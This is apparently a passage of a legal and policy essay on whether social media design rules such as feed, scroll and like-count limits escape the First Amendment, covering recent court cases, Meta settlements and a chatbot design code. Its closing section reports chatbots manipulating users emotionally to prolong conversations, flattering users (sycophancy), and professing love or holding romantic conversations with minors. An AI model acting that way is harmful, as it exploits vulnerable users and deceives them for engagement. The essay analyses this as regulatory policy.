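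Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the decision also hurts minors, who lose an efficient way to find lawful material they enjoy. Davila answered that they can search for it. On YouTube, which hosts 20 billion videos, searching only helps people who know what to look for. The objection applies less to the Neely code, because the code would change the goal of recommendations without ending them. SB 976 forbids part of what Iyer recommends, because without a parent's consent a platform could not use a child's history to predict which posts that child would consider high quality.

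Davila's August ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the outcome. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later that month he refused to block the feed rules during the companies' appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm. The companies pressed their case at the Ninth Circuit in September. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state filed its response in October, arguing that personalized feeds are addictive and harm children. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes another suit, which the three companies filed in November over AB 1709, a newer California law against addictive feeds and features for minors.

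### The case that design is protected anyway

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, disputes the second premise. In *Addiction to Speech and Press*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he grants that infinite scroll usually conveys no message but argues that the First Amendment presumptively protects it as part of the design of a speech product. A magazine publisher can choose between a thick monthly issue and a thin weekly one, and a studio can release a series all at once or an episode at a time. These choices convey no message in themselves, but a government that made them would be controlling how people publish.

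Volokh also doubts that such rules would achieve much. If a site has to put a "read more" button after every ten pages, readers lose little, but someone who can't stop scrolling will probably press the button. He adds that most features people call addictive are ones that many users enjoy. He makes an exception for designs that deny users a choice, such as making an account hard to delete.

The magazine comparison seriously weakens Iyer's second premise. Courts have long protected decisions about how to distribute speech, so part of a publication can't be treated like a car part merely because it conveys no message. But one of Volokh's own examples, sound amplification, shows the limits of his objection. Courts treat a cap on the volume of a concert as a restriction on speech, but they may judge it under intermediate scrutiny if it applies to every kind of music. A design rule could survive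 the same scrutiny if it applied to every kind of content.

Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, develop that reply by arguing that governments could require friction, small obstacles such as a delay before sharing. They see this as a modern version of the "time, place and manner" rules that already govern noise and street demonstrations. Their argument is legally safer than Iyer's because it works even if a court decides that feeds are speech. But it gives a state less freedom than food or car regulation does, since the state must justify each restriction and keep it narrow.

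Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University who studies addiction, thinks courts should look at one feature at a time. He explained his approach on the podcast that Volokh hosts with Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida. Gambling research shows that a near miss keeps people playing, and plaintiffs say platforms use similar tricks, such as spacing out rewards unpredictably. Users never see that timing, so Lawrence thinks there is an argument that it expresses nothing. If it does express something, a rule against it could still be content-neutral.

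Volokh replied that religions also build habits of prayer and giving, and keep members who might be better off leaving. Few people would think a state could require a warning label on tithing. Bambauer made the same point about frightening news and about politicians who test which messages keep supporters loyal. Lawrence answered that a state may apply a general ban to a church too, as Oregon did with the drug peyote. That answer supports a rule against a practice wherever it occurs. It gives less support to a rule written only for social media, because the rule's defenders have to explain why the same practice is acceptable in a newspaper's app.

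The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, published *Addicted to Vagueness* on its blog, Truth on the Market. The post objects to courts punishing companies under broad standards such as negligence without first telling them which designs are illegal. Calling infinite scroll a design feature makes such punishment easier, because courts then presume that a business has fair notice of its general duties. If the feature is protected speech, the law has to be much clearer. Iyer largely agrees about vagueness, which is an argument for a detailed code. The Ninth Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to SB 976 because the law defines an "addictive feed" without relying on the word "addictive".

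Volokh's article and the center's piece respond to the general claim that design falls outside the First Amendment, and neither mentions Iyer. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has opposed laws regulating design in court. One of its lawyers is listed on NetChoice's *Reply in Support of Motion for Second Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed in the challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed much of the injunction NetChoice had won in that case. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), NetChoice had again brought a broad challenge without the evidence that *Moody* requires. States have been winning many of these cases because of how the industry argued them, which leaves open whether design rules fall outside the First Amendment.

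### Section 230

The line between design and speech also matters in lawsuits over harm. Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, so people who sue a platform try to show that its design, rather than users' posts, harmed them. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected an early appeal by Meta. The court said that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. The decision let about 2,400 addiction suits continue but did not rule on how the statute applies to them, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

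Lawyers had expected that if a feed is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment would protect it but Section 230 would protect it less. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that Davila's August order upsets this assumption, since a company could end up with neither protection. Iyer's position depends on that result, because the feed has to count as the company's conduct but not as its speech. A carmaker's choice of brakes fits this description, but a mirror fits it less well, because a company that only reflects its users' interests can argue that it adds nothing of its own to their posts.

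### Which rules are neutral

The label "design" covers rules that would fare very differently in court.

| Rule | Does it depend on what is said? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts by default | No | Survived at the Ninth Circuit |
| Cap on reshares | No | Probably intermediate scrutiny, like a volume limit |
| Limits on very active accounts | No, but it singles out some speakers | Neutral unless it is a disguised way to control content |
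| No infinite scroll or autoplay | No | Disputed whether it restricts speech at all |
| Hidden like counts | Yes, it bars a particular fact | Probably unconstitutional, according to Nelson |
| No engagement weights for politics or health | Yes, by topic | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Published product experiments | It makes a company speak | Uncertain; Davila blocked a different reporting rule in 2024 |

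Minnesota's HF 4400 would also have hidden engagement counts, though only on phones with parental controls. That is closer to the voluntary filters the Ninth Circuit preferred, but it would still have restricted what platforms could display. A court would also be unlikely to consider the bill's limit on new accounts narrow if it could silence every new user.

The most serious problem concerns ranking by topic. Iyer praises platforms that stopped ranking posts on particular subjects higher for getting comments and shares. A company is free to do that, and *Moody* probably protects its choice. But a law requiring it for politics or health would be the clearest kind of content-based rule, because it would apply according to a post's topic. Facebook's most impressive results came from changes limited to those topics. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring the change for every post,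 but the supporting evidence would come from a much narrower test.

A neutral rule can also be open to legal challenge because of its purpose. Volokh argues that the First Amendment protects angry and divisive speech, so a state can't restrict an algorithm out of worry that it will promote such views. Texas lost on a similar point in *Moody*. If lawmakers capped reshares because reshared posts are inflammatory, a court might conclude that they were targeting the posts themselves. Preventing lost sleep or messages from strangers is a much safer reason, because these harms have nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Iyer therefore has a stronger legal case on children's safety than on polarization, the subject that led him to work at Facebook.

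Ranking posts by quality requires someone to decide what quality is. If a law told platforms to promote accurate or civil posts, the state would be judging speech. The Neely code leaves that judgment to users, but someone still has to write the survey questions. Asking people whether a post was worth their time will favor different posts from asking whether it was misleading, and a regulator who prescribes the second question has decided what users should value.

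The law could let each company choose its own question to ask users about quality. But Iyer told Hendrix that there is no established way to measure users' perceptions of quality, and that vague standards let companies comply without improving much. If a legislature defines quality more precisely to prevent this, its rule becomes easier to challenge as a judgment about speech.

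## How laws, trials and chatbot standards have taken up the argument

Legislators, regulators and judges have begun to use the design argument, though courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment allows it. Iyer's closest followers are people he works with. According to the Neely Center's *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, Haidt's team includes the Center's design recommendations in the guidance it gives companies, policymakers and regulators. The Center also works with the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, a network focused on technology's role in conflict. *Prosocial Tech Design Regulation*, a guide by Neely fellow Lena Slachmuijlder, covers safer defaults, oversight of recommendations and friction on viral posts. It also recommends surveying panels of users repeatedly, which would give regulators before-and-after data. Slachmuijlder introduced the guide to media regulators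 from Africa and the French-speaking world in Dakar in December 2025.

The Center sits on the academic panel of Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, and US state attorneys general consult it, so officials listen to Iyer. It is harder to show that a particular law exists because of him. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a guide for courts that Iyer co-wrote, credits the Neely code with influencing legislation in US states, Britain and the European Union but does not name the laws. Minnesota's HF 4400 is the best candidate because it sets numerical values for the code's limits on very active accounts, an idea unusual enough to suggest borrowing. Like the code, California's SB 976 makes children's accounts private by default, but that idea could have come from Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which called for high privacy settings years before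 the Neely code appeared.

### Iyer's reply to Haidt and Schmidt

Haidt agrees with Iyer on much, but their proposals differ. In an essay for The Atlantic, Haidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would flood public debate with garbage, create personalized influencers, keep children online longer and strengthen authoritarian governments. They proposed five reforms. In a reply, Iyer agreed with them about the dangers but revised four of the reforms. Haidt wrote in his introduction to the reply that he should have used more of Iyer's suggestions in the essay.

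Haidt and Schmidt wanted platforms to authenticate every user, but Iyer would hold users accountable without identifying them. He argues that Uber drivers and eBay sellers behave well to protect their ratings, while plenty of people do harm online under their own names. Anonymity also protects people who discuss politics in authoritarian countries. But an Uber rating is worth protecting because a driver who loses it can't easily start again. One reader replied that on Reddit, which Iyer had offered as a model, anyone can open a new account for free. His plan therefore works only if new accounts have little reach until they earn trust.

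The essay also called for marks on AI-generated images and audio. Iyer expects bad actors to leave the marks off, so he would mark trustworthy material instead. Software would register an image when someone creates or edits it, and viewers could then check where it came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others are developing such systems. This approach relies on honest publishers, who have a reason to mark their material, but it can't detect a false caption on a genuine photograph.

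Haidt and Schmidt asked for data transparency in general, but Iyer would concentrate on product experiments. He argues that an AI system's code reveals little about its effects, whereas an experiment shows what happens when a company changes the system. He would also replace their broad proposal on liability with a design code, so that companies know in advance what they will be liable for. Governments, school boards, parents' groups and app stores could all press companies to follow the code.

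He did not address the last reform, which would raise the age at which children can open accounts without a parent's consent from 13 to 16. This rule governs who may use a platform rather than how the platform works. It also fits poorly with Iyer's doubts about age checks, because a company can't enforce it without some way to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Iyer pointed to recent progress in age verification, but a judge in New Mexico later found that verifying age is much harder for young teenagers than for those near 18.

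### State of New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The case went to a jury trial under the state's Unfair Practices Act from February 2 to March 24, 2026. Jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, and how many of them had used the platforms as a result. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of evidence on whether the platforms themselves had harmed the public.

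On August 6, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which declares Facebook and Instagram a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Meta's lawyers had argued that if a factory pollutes, a court may stop the emissions but may not close the factory or obstruct production. Judge Biedscheid agreed and built his reasoning on their analogy. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Iyer draws much the same distinction with his analogy of a dirty stream.

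Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment, and to change its products for New Mexico users for five years. He refused to order several of the changes the state wanted most.

| Subject | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with strangers | Private accounts by default; no recommending minors' accounts to adults; no messages to minors from unconnected adults | Recommended connections create the greatest risk of exploitation |
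| Push notifications | None for minors overnight or in school hours, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from connections | Little connection with content |
| Like counts | Hidden from minors unless a parent agrees | Meta adds them without altering the post |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month for minors, across both platforms | Many teenagers find the apps very hard to put down |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | Close to content, and competitors would keep them |
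| Recommendation algorithms | No change to ranking | Vague requests that would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 |
| Age checks | Meta's own plan, not the state's stricter one | Federal children's privacy law, and users would leave for other platforms |
| Encrypted messages | Still unavailable on Instagram, still allowed on Facebook | Few New Mexico teenagers use Facebook |
| Independent monitor | None for now | The state had not defined what the monitor would measure |

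Section 230 did not stop the case, because New Mexico blamed Meta's features and not its users' posts. But Biedscheid decided that Section 230 and the First Amendment limited what he could order. He considered autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations closely tied to content, since they determine how people see other users' posts, and like counts much less so. The Ninth Circuit, however, had treated a like count as a fact about a post that California could not make platforms hide. Courts also differed on personalized feeds. Biedscheid left Meta's algorithms alone in the same month that Davila refused to block California's restrictions on such feeds. Judges who accept a distinction between design and content can therefore disagree about which one a feature belongs to, which makes it risky to base a law on that distinction.

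*Anderson v. TikTok*, one of Biedscheid's precedents, also fits poorly with Iyer's claim that feeds are not speech. In that case, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok because its algorithm's recommendations were the company's own expression.

Biedscheid found that Meta's engagement features harm teenagers but ordered no change to its ranking algorithm, and that refusal matters most for Iyer. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they truly value and measure that value over longer periods, which is close to what the Neely code proposes. Biedscheid called the state's requests "vague and aspirational", which is a good argument for the kind of detailed code Iyer wants. He also worried that an order against one company would damage it while its competitors carried on. Iyer makes the same argument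 for common standards. A legislature could address both problems, but it would still face the constitutional one.

Meta also disputed causation. Its experts said studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed all the evidence together. One of those witnesses, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Ward used the medical literature and a 2023 survey of students, and adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded. That adjustment can't fully rule out that unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online.

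His estimate also covers all social media, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than use Instagram. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on educators who said Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than any other platform. He held that Meta was responsible if it was a substantial cause, even though poverty, abuse and other companies also contributed. He then reduced the payment to reflect Meta's market share.

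Meta did better on feasibility. Biedscheid wrote that he was "in large measure" adopting Meta's proposals on problematic use. The monthly limit averages three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. He relied mainly on warnings and education to address autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, so teenagers who have trouble putting the phone down will have to act on the advice themselves. The warnings include a banner that teenagers will see at least once a week.

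In a trial involving Meta, Iyer testified as an expert on how social media affects children, according to Beth Newcomb's article for USC Today, which does not name the case. Biedscheid's judgment cites many experts but not Iyer, so it is not direct evidence that he influenced the result.

### Los Angeles and the states' settlement

A Los Angeles jury addressed design more directly in March 2026, when it found Meta and Google liable for harm to a plaintiff known as KGM, who received $6 million (Fortune, 2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner quotes Meta as complaining that the plaintiffs were trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The appeal could test whether a jury can blame a platform for its features without also blaming it for what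 users posted.

More state cases reached trial that summer. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had already testified in Los Angeles and New Mexico, testified in Tennessee and then in a federal trial in Oakland (The Irish Times, 2026). Tennessee settled in August (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*). The Oakland trial ended in a much larger agreement, under which Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, while Texas gets more than $1 billion separately (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

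PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on August 26. Teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and Meta will hide like counts by default. Expert Institute, a company that finds expert witnesses for lawyers, adds that teenagers and parents can opt out of the algorithmic feed. Because Meta agreed to these terms, the settlement leaves open whether a state could have imposed them. The opt-out does nothing for the many people who never change a setting. A cap on hours is less precise than the Neely code, since it treats an hour of regretted scrolling the same as an hour of talking to friends.

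The terms about competitors are more original. EPIC notes that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching rules, and CyberInsider reports that Meta's own time limits could become stricter if competitors adopt comparable protections. Iyer objects that under voluntary reform, a careful company loses users to a careless one. Under these terms, Meta pays the full amount and faces the toughest limits only if its rivals accept limits too. Biedscheid could not have arranged this, because Meta was the only company before him.

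The company could still weaken any such agreement by complying as little as possible. During the states' case at the Oakland trial, lawyers showed the product design director, Francesco Fogu, an internal Instagram document about regulation that read, "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Fogu said he did not remember whether he had written it.

### A framework for court remedies

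*Designing Technology Remedies*, which Tech Justice Law (2026) launched with the Neely Center and the Knight-Georgetown Institute in May, is largely about this problem. Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including some from cases over tobacco, vaping and privacy. They concluded that damages alone rarely change how a company behaves, especially when it can pay them out of profits.

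Chapman and colleagues want courts to prohibit the features that caused the harm, or at least require companies to turn them off by default. There are precedents for both kinds of restriction. The e-cigarette company JUUL agreed to limits on bulk purchases, and Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to turn off voice and text chat for children by default. Because both companies consented, however, these examples are weak evidence of what a judge can impose on a company that resists. Chapman and colleagues rank better controls and reporting tools second, and expect less from them because few people use them.

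The remaining remedies concern how the company makes decisions. A senior officer would oversee compliance, employees' pay and targets would reflect the aims of the court order, and an independent monitor could audit the company. The company would also keep a comparison group like the one in *Better Feeds*, and outsiders would survey users about their experiences. These measurements make minimal compliance harder, because a company that replaces a forbidden autoplay feature with something that works almost as well can't easily hide a survey showing that teenagers still lose as much sleep.

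Biedscheid objected to a monitor because New Mexico had not given the monitor a clear standard. Regular surveys could have supplied one, though the parties would still have had to agree on what counted as improvement. The multistate settlement does include an independent auditor. Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training, a common requirement in federal privacy settlements, because they found no evidence that it leads to structural improvements in design. They could not agree whether courts should ever remove encrypted or disappearing messages, which protect privacy but also hide abuse.

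### Chatbots that write the words themselves

The framework covers AI chatbots as well as social media, and Iyer is following the same strategy with both. The Neely Center has published a Social AI Chatbot Design Code for general chatbots and for AI companions, assistants and therapists. The code is meant to preserve the information and efficiency people want from these products while reducing the social and emotional risks. The Center says the code informs companies, state attorneys general and Tech Justice Law, which is suing chatbot companies. The Young People's Alliance cites the code in its legislative work. As with the social media code, most of the evidence for this influence comes from the Center and its partners.

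*Designing Technology Remedies* gives several examples of safer chatbot design. Minors would by default get a version that doesn't imitate a human. Companies could not let a chatbot use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, for instance by making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. Courts could limit what a chatbot remembers between sessions, so that it can't use a vulnerable person's history to tailor its replies. They could also address sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, which can result from training even if nobody intends it.

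A limit on memory is a design rule in Iyer's sense because it applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. Enforcing a ban on making users feel guilty, however, requires someone to read the chatbot's replies. On social media, Iyer could argue for regulating the system that distributes posts without regulating the posts themselves, but with a chatbot the company's own product writes the text, and many of the design choices that worry him are about how it writes.

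Section 230 is a weaker defense for chatbot companies because, as Boies Schiller Flexner explains, a chatbot's output comes from the company's own model, not from a user. But chatbot rules may face a bigger First Amendment problem, because a rule about which words a product may produce looks more like a rule on speech than a ban on autoplay does.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. The company argued that even if a chatbot has nothing of its own to express, its users have a right to receive what it writes. The argument is serious because people value many texts without caring what their writers meant, and a government that controlled chatbots' answers could control what people learn. In May 2025, Judge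 Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.

Conway draws the same distinction as Iyer, but in a much harder case. Weak age checks are a defect in an app by any ordinary standard. A chatbot telling a child it loves him might be a defect too, but that alleged defect consists of what the chatbot says. The defendants settled before trial, as Chapman and colleagues note, so no jury or appeals court decided where to draw the distinction.

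Biedscheid's judgment requires Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with minors in New Mexico. When Meta expressed surprise that teenagers were not using the chatbots as intended, Biedscheid answered that anyone should have expected it. The order is easy to defend as child protection, but it regulates content, because it depends entirely on the subject of the conversation. Biedscheid did not discuss the First Amendment in that part of the judgment, although it had stopped him from restricting infinite scroll.

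A rule closer to Iyer's original argument would address what companies train chatbots to achieve. A legislature could forbid companies to train models for minors to maximize the length or frequency of conversations, just as it could forbid ranking a feed that way. The rule would apply to every topic, and an auditor could check the training goals without judging individual replies. It might still miss a chatbot that becomes manipulative for some other reason. Asking users what they value would not fully solve the problem either, because people often like flattery, and a model trained on their immediate approval may learn to flatter them. Users would have to be asked later, once they could tell whether the advice had helped.
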